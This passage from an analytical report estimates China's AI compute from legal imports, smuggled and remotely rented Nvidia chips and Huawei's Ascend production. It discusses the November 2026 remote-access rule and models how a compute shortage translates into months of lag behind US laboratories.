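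The servers' average price is stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues divided the value of the servers on the Malaysian and Indonesian routes by their number and got $350,000 to $450,000 per server. That is about what a server full of top AI chips costs, and far more than a general-purpose server. Since the average includes some general-purpose servers, a large share of the value must come from AI servers. The average also rose sharply in 2026, above that of the servers Taiwan sends to the United States. On this basis, they count at least $11 billion of AI servers in 2026.

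Calling the public trade statistics "infallible" is too strong, because an average price cannot identify a chip. In the data, a server full of H200s, which an exporter could license from January 2026, may look much like one full of banned Blackwell chips. Licensed H200s have to ship from the United States, so they should not arrive through Malaysia, but statistics that record only where goods were made cannot separate the two routes. Customs data also don't show who ended up with the servers, or whether a laboratory managed to connect them into one large machine. Servers that smugglers label as something else are not counted at all.

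The $11 billion also covers only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. At $400,000 per server, it would buy about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if every server holds the usual eight. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw less than half a gigawatt. The rest of the capacity has to come from earlier years and other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but the evidence for this is in the private model.

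To compare 1.5 gigawatts with the other estimates, we have to guess what the number includes. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converted it to "up to 1.5 million" chips, at one kilowatt each. An H100 is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.4 with its share of the server and cooling. So 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.1 million H100s if SemiAnalysis meant the power of whole data centres, or over 2 million if it meant the chips alone. Newer chips do more work per watt, so counting them as H100 equivalents would raise either number.

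This is well above Epoch's median, but the two may not conflict. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis's price data suggest that the trade grew sharply after that. The closest public comparison is Epoch's own check of trade data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch calls the difference "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That figure covers one route over two years, so the gap between it and $11 billion in a single year reflects a wider count as well as a growing trade.

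It seems safe to conclude that smugglers had brought several hundred thousand H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. A total above a million by late 2026 is plausible, but that estimate relies much more than the 2025 figure does on a model that only subscribers can see.

### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. A company in Hangzhou, for example, can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without any chip crossing a border. Export rules govern the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing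 Capabilities* (2026). The opinion was not written with large AI models in mind, but it remained the Bureau's position for four years after the Bureau restricted the chips themselves.

Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, have needed a licence to receive advanced chips even in other countries. The Diffusion Rule later moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations, so when the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule, exporters began to ask whether the requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. Officials added that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". The requirement covers only destinations outside the United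 States, so Chinese companies could legally build data centres in the country and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

Until November 2026, a Chinese firm could not import a restricted chip into Malaysia, but a Singaporean firm could import one and rent it to the Chinese firm. The best-documented example is Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Bloomberg's analysis of customs records put the hardware at roughly 136,000 chips, as cited in *Nvidia* (Dubitsky, 2026). That works out at about $34,000 per chip, a plausible price for one of Nvidia's best chips plus its share of the server.

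American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling some of its chips into China. Huang testified that he had not believed the company was doing this, and that Nvidia was still investigating. If the suspicion is right, some of those 136,000 chips may count as smuggled, and adding the two channels together could count them twice.

Nobody has published a firm total for Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* instead estimates how much compute is available to rent worldwide. It starts with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch's figures for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute reserved by the leading American laboratories leaves about 9 million available to rent. Chinese customers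 use an unknown share of this, but a 5% share would be 450,000 H100-equivalents. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

#### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security filed an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) to close this gap. It took effect on publication three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

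Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "a significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in certain countries, or to their subsidiaries. The countries are Macau and those under an American arms embargo, including China. The Federal Register text covers data centres "wherever located", provided they serve such customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the rule much more narrowly, as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. A data centre that takes on such customers later will need a licence then.

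Operators that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau is threatening future exports because it cannot switch off chips that have already left the country, but most operators will want to buy the next generation. Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau makes "contestable assertions" about whether some of these earlier arrangements were legal.

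Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, either at one data centre or across several that operate as one. Reaching that score takes about 760 H200s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about 2,000 H800s, which have the same processing score as the H100. With 760 of them, the run would have taken five months instead of two. So a Chinese laboratory could still do serious work just below the threshold, but its training runs would be much smaller than the largest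 ones.

The threshold is also likely to hinder training more than serving users, although the Bureau's stated purpose covers the "training or running" of advanced models. A training run spread over many small, unconnected data centres would lose most of the chips' speed to the slow links between them. Serving users is easier to divide, because each server can answer its own users. A Chinese company might rent 700 chips in each of twenty unrelated places and run a large service on them, if it could find the operators and if officials did not treat the sites as linked.

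Its first effects reached well beyond Chinese tenants. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for such projects. How long this lasts will depend on how many licences the Bureau grants.

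### Enough for a training run, or for an industry

A few tens of thousands of chips can be enough to train a very good model, and V3's final run needed far fewer. Supplying an industry takes millions. Leaks of tens of thousands of chips could therefore undermine controls meant to hold back China's best models, but would do much less to undermine controls meant to limit its wider AI industry.

Rented chips do the most to undermine an attempt to delay China's best models, because they come in large clusters that somebody else has already connected, cooled and tested. Megaspeed alone had enough chips for several big training runs at once, if it put them in a few large sites. Smuggled chips are harder to use. A laboratory that buys them a few hundred at a time has to collect matching parts, connect them and keep them running without the manufacturer's help, though a rich company needs to manage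 this only once.

Legal sales matter more than smuggling for China's total computing power. The H20s sold in 2024 helped the wider industry far more than they helped anyone build a leading model. The H200 is good at both training and inference, and the cap could allow up to a million of them into China. A government that mainly wanted to limit how much AI China can run would worry more about the rule allowing these sales than about smuggling.

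Better enforcement would also do much more to slow China's wider AI industry than its best models. If American agents had stopped 90% of the smuggling in Epoch's median estimate, China's total compute at the end of 2025 would have been almost a third smaller, a serious loss for its cloud companies and their customers. But the remaining 10% would still have been 66,000 H100-equivalents, more than thirty times what DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3.

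## Chips made in China, and the total it can use

By April 2026, the Chinese electronics company Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This was partly because Nvidia had almost stopped selling chips there. The comparison uses the chips' rated speeds and leaves out smuggled chips. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are Chinese designs, but until recently many of their most important parts came from Taiwan and South Korea. American controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many Ascend chips Huawei can make without those parts.

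### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light. In one exposure, a DUV machine can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, but a 7-nanometre chip needs some lines at about half that spacing ("7-nanometre" is the name of a chip generation, not a measurement). So engineers print every second line, then print the remaining lines in the gaps. The finest layers may need three or four passes. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, before it moved to EUV.

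Each pass takes machine time and adds another chance to ruin the chip, through a speck of dust or a misalignment of a few nanometres. Suppose a chip has ten fine layers and 99% of chips survive each pass. Then 90% of the chips work at the end if each layer takes one pass, but only 67% if each takes four. SMIC also needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips, according to a JP Morgan estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

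AI chips suffer most because they are big. Defects land more or less at random, so the share of dies (single pieces of silicon) that escape them falls exponentially with size:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area).

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processor work. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei seems to have switched to smaller dies to reduce these losses. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. At Epoch's assumed defect rate, that change would raise the share of working dies from 18% to 35%.

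The equipment controls are harder to enforce than a ban on EUV machines alone, because a DUV machine that makes ordinary chips for cars can also make 7-nanometre chips. Enforcement therefore depends on which factory owns the machine. Heim says blacklisted Chinese companies built physical bridges to neighbouring buildings that were not on the list. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that ASML could still sell China a DUV model good enough for 7 nanometres. They add that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules six months late or never, and Chinese firms used the delays to order years' worth of machines.

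As a result, SMIC has kept expanding. Patel and colleagues estimated its capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. The controls have limited the quality of its chips more than its production capacity. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until at least 2030.

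### The Mate 60 Pro

In late August 2023, while the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro without announcing what was inside. Engineers who took the phone apart found a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Many in Washington took this as proof that the controls had failed, since the October 2022 rules were supposed to hold Chinese factories well short of 7 nanometres. Raimondo told Congress in September that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale.

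The Mate 60 Pro is mixed evidence on whether the controls delay particular achievements. SMIC had already reached 7 nanometres in July 2021, so the phone mainly showed that the 2022 rules had not stopped SMIC from using that process. But Huawei had sold a phone with a 7-nanometre processor in 2018 and one with a 5-nanometre processor in 2020, both made by TSMC. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and the Mate 60 Pro put Huawei roughly where it had been five years before. That is a long delay, but the 2020 cut-off and the ban on EUV machines caused more of it than the 2022 rules did.

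Raimondo's doubt about scale now looks wrong for phones, which Huawei ships by the tens of millions, but it has held up better for AI chips. At the defect rate Epoch assumes, a wafer yields about 30 times as many working phone processors as working AI dies of the largest size. Patel and colleagues say phone processors therefore made better business sense, so SMIC gave the Ascend only a small share of its advanced capacity. Huawei got most of its early AI dies from outside SMIC.

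### Three million dies from TSMC

TSMC could not legally make advanced chips for Huawei after 2020. In 2024 it emerged that TSMC had made them anyway, for a customer acting as Huawei's proxy. Epoch identifies the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese company that bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Heim estimates that TSMC made about three million dies for this customer, and Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. Heim blames TSMC for skipping basic checks on the customer.

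Heim equates the three million dies to about a million H100s. This matches ChinaTalk's figures, which count the older Ascend 910B, a one-die chip, as about a third of an H100. A million H100s is more than twice the 460,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has ever bought legally from Nvidia and AMD. The dies were also cheap, at $500 million in total, or about $170 each.

TSMC may have made most of the processors in AI chips that appeared to be Chinese-made. ChinaTalk counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs made by early 2026. Each 910C contains two dies, so these chips needed about 1.9 million dies, and TSMC had delivered a million more than that. Even if packaging ruined a fifth of TSMC's dies, the rest could have supplied all of these chips, though SMIC made some of them. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by the middle of 2026. They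 also believed that Huawei was still getting network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity free for AI chips.

### Memory as the tighter limit

China had much less domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to rely on. HBM is hard to make because a factory has to thin the memory dies and run thousands of vertical wires through each stack. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had shipped very little HBM by late 2025.

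Huawei relied on a stockpile for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) too. Patel and colleagues count 13 million HBM stacks that reached China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million in the month between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and the compliance deadline. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips, close to the roughly 1.45 million that TSMC's dies could make.

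In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run out of HBM before it ran out of dies. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascends, although China could have made dies for over 5 million. If they were right, the HBM shortage was holding back more than nine-tenths of Huawei's potential output. They concluded that, without smuggling, China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025.

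Huawei has partly reduced its dependence on HBM by making a chip that doesn't need it. The Ascend 950PR, on sale since early 2026, probably uses cheaper memory similar to that in phones. This memory transfers 1.6 terabytes per second, half as much as the 910C's. Huawei sells the chip mainly for the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt. The model can read all the words of the prompt together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic each time it fetches the parameters, and slower memory matters less. Writing the reply one word at a time needs much faster memory. For that stage Huawei has the 950DT, which has the same processor but uses HBM.

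### How many chips, and how good

In 2025 the US Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues thought this was far too low. They counted 507,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025, and Epoch's estimate for 2025 is also about 800,000. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. A large share of the 805,000 contained Taiwanese dies and Korean memory, and China could have made far fewer from its own parts.

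The same question explains most of the spread in estimates for 2026. Epoch's central estimate is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It consists of:

- 750,000 of the 950PR, with slower memory;
- 430,000 of the 910C, with foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers;
- 240,000 of the 950DT, with Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 of the 950DT, with smuggled HBM.

Each 950 counts as half an H100, so the chips with Chinese HBM come to only about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Adding the 950PR brings the total to 500,000, and the other 380,000 come from chips with foreign memory. Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from IFP, equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, or roughly 150,000 to 400,000 H100s. Epoch's figure is also higher than Huawei's own plans from a year earlier. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* (2025) reported a target of up to 1.6 million dies, enough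 for only about a million chips.

Even the highest of these figures is small next to Nvidia's output. Epoch expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, four times as many as Huawei. Because each Nvidia chip is much faster, they would come to 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times as much compute as Huawei's.

Huawei has announced two new chips for 2027, the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the 960DT, the training version, is three quarters early, though Huawei admits that supply cannot keep up with demand. It is harder to predict how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch expects the foreign HBM stockpile to be gone by 2027. CXMT should nearly double its HBM capacity during 2027 and again in 2028, but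 Epoch projects that Chinese HBM alone would support just under a million H100-equivalents even in 2028. So 2027 could be a worse year than 2026 unless Huawei keeps making large numbers of chips with slower memory or finds more smuggled HBM.

Huawei's 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly half the 1,979 trillion of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic, which both chips support. Its memory is only twice as fast, at 8 terabytes per second against 4. If the 950DT costs about $20,000, as Epoch assumes, and the B300 $40,000, the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore a better substitute for Nvidia's in answering users, which depends more on memory speed, than in training.

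Huawei tries to make up for its weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia puts 72 in a single rack. A Huawei system due at the end of 2026 will connect 8,192 chips, but distant chips will share congested links, so its real speed will depend heavily on how well the software divides the work. Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, and DeepSeek gave up on training a model with Huawei's Ascend chips even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Heim adds that using more chips for the same work also takes more energy.

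### The total, and the ratio to the United States

ChinaTalk has published the most detailed sum of all the compute that Chinese companies can use. It covers chips acquired up to about the start of 2026:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
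| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk describes the range for the total as having 90% confidence, but its low end is the sum of the four low figures and its high end is the sum of the four high figures. The four sources are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a 90% range should be narrower, unless the estimates share an error.

A second article, ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, estimated the total from how the chips are used. Its author estimated that serving users and other inference keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. Allowing for idle time, that takes 431,000 chips, and training takes another 128,000. He then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, and divided the sum by 20% to get 2.8 million. The match with the first estimate depends almost entirely on that 20% assumption. With 10% the answer would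 be 5.6 million, and with 30% it would be 1.9 million. The last step also seems to count some idle time twice. Dividing only the compute actually running by 20% would give about 1.4 million.

A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a better check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 quadrillion operations per second at the end of 2025. If those are 16-bit operations, the usual measure in China, that equals 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented chips. But nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the speech's figure includes smuggled chips.

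Roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and five American companies owned over 70% of them, or about 14 million, according to Epoch AI. That is 5 times ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million for China, or 3 to 8 times across ChinaTalk's range. If we count only chips that Chinese companies had bought legally or made, about 5% of the world total, the ratio rises to 14 to 1. Heim's 2025 estimate of 10 to 1 lies between the two. The American figure leaves out smaller cloud companies, but it includes chips that the five companies rent to foreigners, some of them Chinese.

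China will have about 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, according to an October estimate by IFP that the Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. If we add Nvidia's 23 million for 2026 to the earlier 20 million and assume that American companies still own 70%, they will have about 30 million, or about 6.5 times as many. If IFP's estimate is as uncertain as ChinaTalk's, China could have between 3 million and 8 million, which puts the ratio between 4 and 10. Nvidia's latest chips won't all be running by December, which would lower the ratio, but counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves would raise it.

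Government decisions could change the ratio more than better counting would. IFP attributes 24% of China's compute to chips rented abroad. If the November 2026 rule on remote access cut off all of them, China would have 3.5 million and the ratio would be nearly 9 to 1. Legal imports could lower the ratio. IFP (2026) estimated that a million H200s, about the most that the January rule allows, would give Chinese laboratories around four times as much compute as China could make in 2026. But as of June, China had not let its AI companies buy the advanced chips that the US had approved, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).

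### Whether the gap is closing

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours the controls, sees little prospect of China catching up. Its *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) argues that China cannot mass-produce a chip comparable to the best American ones without EUV machines. Epoch's forecasts support this outlook. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with a huge expansion of Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

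Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is more hopeful. In February 2025, he told President Xi Jinping that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chipmaking. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip industry by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. China could reach that target mostly with older kinds of chips, so reaching it would be weak evidence of progress in AI chips. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes one Chinese analyst who sees domestic chips closing in on the H200 and another who says they can already handle many inference tasks. A third names advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck.

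The claim about the H200 is plausible. Memory bandwidth matters most for writing replies, and the 950DT's 4 terabytes per second is not far below the H200's 4.8. But the H200 dates from 2023, and Nvidia has since released faster chips. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in the speed of their best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. It doesn't expect Huawei to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, until the end of 2028.

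China is catching up in the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028, Nvidia's advantage in HBM supply should fall to 11 times, while its advantage in compute per gigabyte should rise to 9 times, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. China would then mainly lack good processors, and only better chipmaking could fix that.

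Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area with LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of circuits. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists it among the advances that are narrowing the gap, along with Huawei's large clusters and its own memory. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Folding is harder for AI chips, which are much larger and hotter. A stack works only if both of its dies work, so at the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of all phone-sized stacks would work, but only about 1% of stacks made from the largest AI dies. Huawei plans its first folded Ascend AI chip for 2030, while Nvidia is expected to ship stacked AI chips in 2028, made with a denser process.

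## How a shortage of chips turns into a delay

A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute can usually build what the rival built some months earlier, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. The delay depends on the compute ratio and on how fast both laboratories are improving. With plausible figures, a tenfold shortage of training compute delays a laboratory by about nine months if its compute grows as fast as its rival's. If its compute stops growing, the delay is longer and increases every year.

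### Why old capabilities get cheaper while leaders stay ahead

Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, asked who benefits when costs fall like this. In their model, money buys a number of operations, and those operations yield a level of performance:

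operations = f_h(spending)

performance = f_a(operations)

The first function represents hardware, which improves as chips get faster and cheaper. The second represents algorithmic efficiency, which improves as researchers find better methods. Export controls directly affect only the first, so a billion dollars buys a Chinese laboratory fewer operations than an American one.

An improvement in either function has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more laboratories can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody has reached before, which is the performance effect. If a new ability appears once models pass a certain level, a company with a huge budget gets there first. One with a smaller budget follows after further improvements, and eventually a hobbyist can do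 it too, though by then the first company is well past that level.

So a shortage of chips delays a capability but does not prevent it. Pilz and colleagues think the delay can be useful. If dangerous abilities appear first in a few companies' models, those companies can, for example, find and fix security holes before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biotechnology, where even a much better model may not find a defence against what a weaker one can design.

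Leaders can also lose their advantage when there is little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has helped little since. If some military task has a similar ceiling, the American lead in it could disappear even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed the same. In direct contests, however, a small advantage can be worth a lot.

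### From a compute ratio to a number of months

We can derive a formula for the lag from the model if we add some assumptions. Suppose both laboratories use equally good methods, and the efficiency of those methods improves by a factor of *a* each year. Suppose also that the compute in each laboratory's largest training run grows by a factor of *c* each year, and that the follower always has 1/*k* of the leader's compute. A run's "effective compute" is its number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and we assume that models with equal effective compute are equally capable.

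Set the leader's effective compute today at 1. The follower's is 1/*k* today and (*a* × *c*)^t / *k* after *t* years. It reaches the leader's present level when (*a* × *c*)^t = *k*, so

lag in years = ln *k* / ln(*a* × *c*),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

For example, if *k* = 10, *a* = 6 and *c* = 4, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and the follower needs about 8.7 months, the time effective compute takes to grow tenfold. The value for *c* comes from Pilz and colleagues, who cite evidence that the compute in the largest runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. The value for *a* is a recent estimate, discussed below.

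The lag grows only with the logarithm of the ratio *k*, so at these growth rates every doubling of *k* adds 2.6 months, whether from 1 to 2 or from 10 to 20. If the United States halved China's compute again, and the largest Chinese training run also shrank by half, China's best models would fall less than three months further behind, while its cloud companies and their customers would lose half their capacity.

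A follower that trained for longer to avoid the delay would lose about as much time. If a normal run takes three months, a laboratory with half the chips needs six, and the extra three months are about as long as the 2.6-month lag.

### If the follower's compute stops growing

The formula assumes that the follower's compute also quadruples every year, which is a strong assumption for a country under export controls. At the other extreme, the controls might freeze the follower's largest training run at a tenth the size of the leader's present one. Only better methods could then make up the tenfold difference, which would take 15 months if they improved sixfold a year.

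Meanwhile the leader keeps adding chips. A model it builds a year from now will have 24 times today's effective compute. To match that model, the follower needs a 240-fold gain from methods alone, which will take about 37 months from now. The lag will then be almost 25 months, up from 15, and it grows by about nine months for each further year of the leader's progress.

Comparing the best models on a given day gives a much shorter lag than the time the follower will need to match the leader's newest release. On the day of the freeze, the follower's best model matches what the leader had 8.7 months earlier. A year later, it matches what the leader had about 14 months earlier. This backward-looking lag grows by only five months a year, so a freeze takes a while to show. After six months, the lag would be only two or three months longer, which is easy to miss when laboratories release their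 models at irregular intervals.

China is between these extremes, because it gets more chips every year but not as many as the United States. If its largest runs doubled in size each year while American ones quadrupled, a tenfold shortage would put China 11 months behind, and the lag would grow by a little over three months each year.

### Concentrating compute in one run

The *k* in the formula is the ratio of compute between two training runs, which can be very different from the ratio between the two countries' total compute. *k* equals the national ratio multiplied by the American laboratory's share of US compute and divided by the Chinese laboratory's share of Chinese compute.

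Suppose the United States has ten times as much compute as China, roughly in line with the estimates in the previous section. An American laboratory puts 5% of its country's compute into a training run, and a Chinese laboratory puts in 20% of China's. The run ratio is then 10 × 5/20 = 2.5, and the lag falls from 8.7 months to about 3.5. If the Chinese laboratory put in 50%, its run would be as large as the American one and the lag would be zero.

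China as a whole still has a tenth of the United States' compute, and concentrating that compute in one run leaves less for everyone else in China. If China has 100 units and the United States 1,000, and their runs use 20 and 50, then 80 and 950 units remain. The United States then has almost 12 times as much compute for all other uses.

The real figures are less extreme but show the same pattern. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the compute ratio at about 9 to 1 nationally, but only about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart. At the growth rates used above, these ratios would mean lags of 8.3 and 4.7 months respectively. Parrack concludes that the real American advantage is the national compute lead rather than a few months' lead in research, and that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States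 could run about nine times as many copies of them.

Concentrating chips has practical limits. China's chips belong to competing companies, some of which would have to give theirs up. The chips would also have to work together as one machine, which is difficult when the stock includes Huawei chips, several generations of Nvidia chips and rented servers in Malaysia.

### How fast methods improve

Estimates of *a* have risen over the years, though they measure different things. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Later work on image classifiers, which Pilz and colleagues cite, found that the compute needed halved every nine months, an improvement of 2.5-fold a year.

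The sixfold figure for recent general models comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). A single test can't track progress over several years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass, so Ho and colleagues combined 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability. To estimate how much capability extra compute adds when the methods stay the same, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. On average, multiplying compute by some factor raised capability by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of that factor. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models, about 0.3 points a year, to better methods. Getting 0.3 points from compute alone would take about six times as much compute.

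This estimate is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families give about fivefold and fourfold, and the third gives twentyfold. With statistical error, the range is from 1 to 50, where a value of 1 would mean that methods are not improving. An alternative calculation, based on the models that get the most out of their compute, gives ninefold.

Much of this uncertainty cancels out, however, when estimating the lag. On Ho and colleagues' scale, having a tenth of the compute lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year, so the follower is about 8.4 months behind. Using each of the three Llama families separately gives lags between 6 and 10 months. The range is narrow because, if compute adds little capability, methods must have contributed more of the past progress, but a shortage of compute also does less harm. If the follower's compute is frozen,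 the uncertainty doesn't cancel, and the same three families give a range of 8 to 21 months.

The assumption that growth rates stay constant is also weak. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before. Ho and colleagues found a similar change around April 2024, from 0.35 points a year to 0.69. A tenfold shortage of compute meant a lag of 13 months at the earlier pace, but less than seven at the later one. A shrinking lag is therefore weak evidence that a country has overcome its shortage, because faster progress on both sides would also shorten the lag.

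Progress may have accelerated again in 2026. OpenAI published the "pretraining loss" of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If capability had accelerated as much, and Chinese laboratories had sped up too, a lag of several months would have shrunk to a few weeks. But capability scores haven't accelerated as much, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

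### Compute against algorithms

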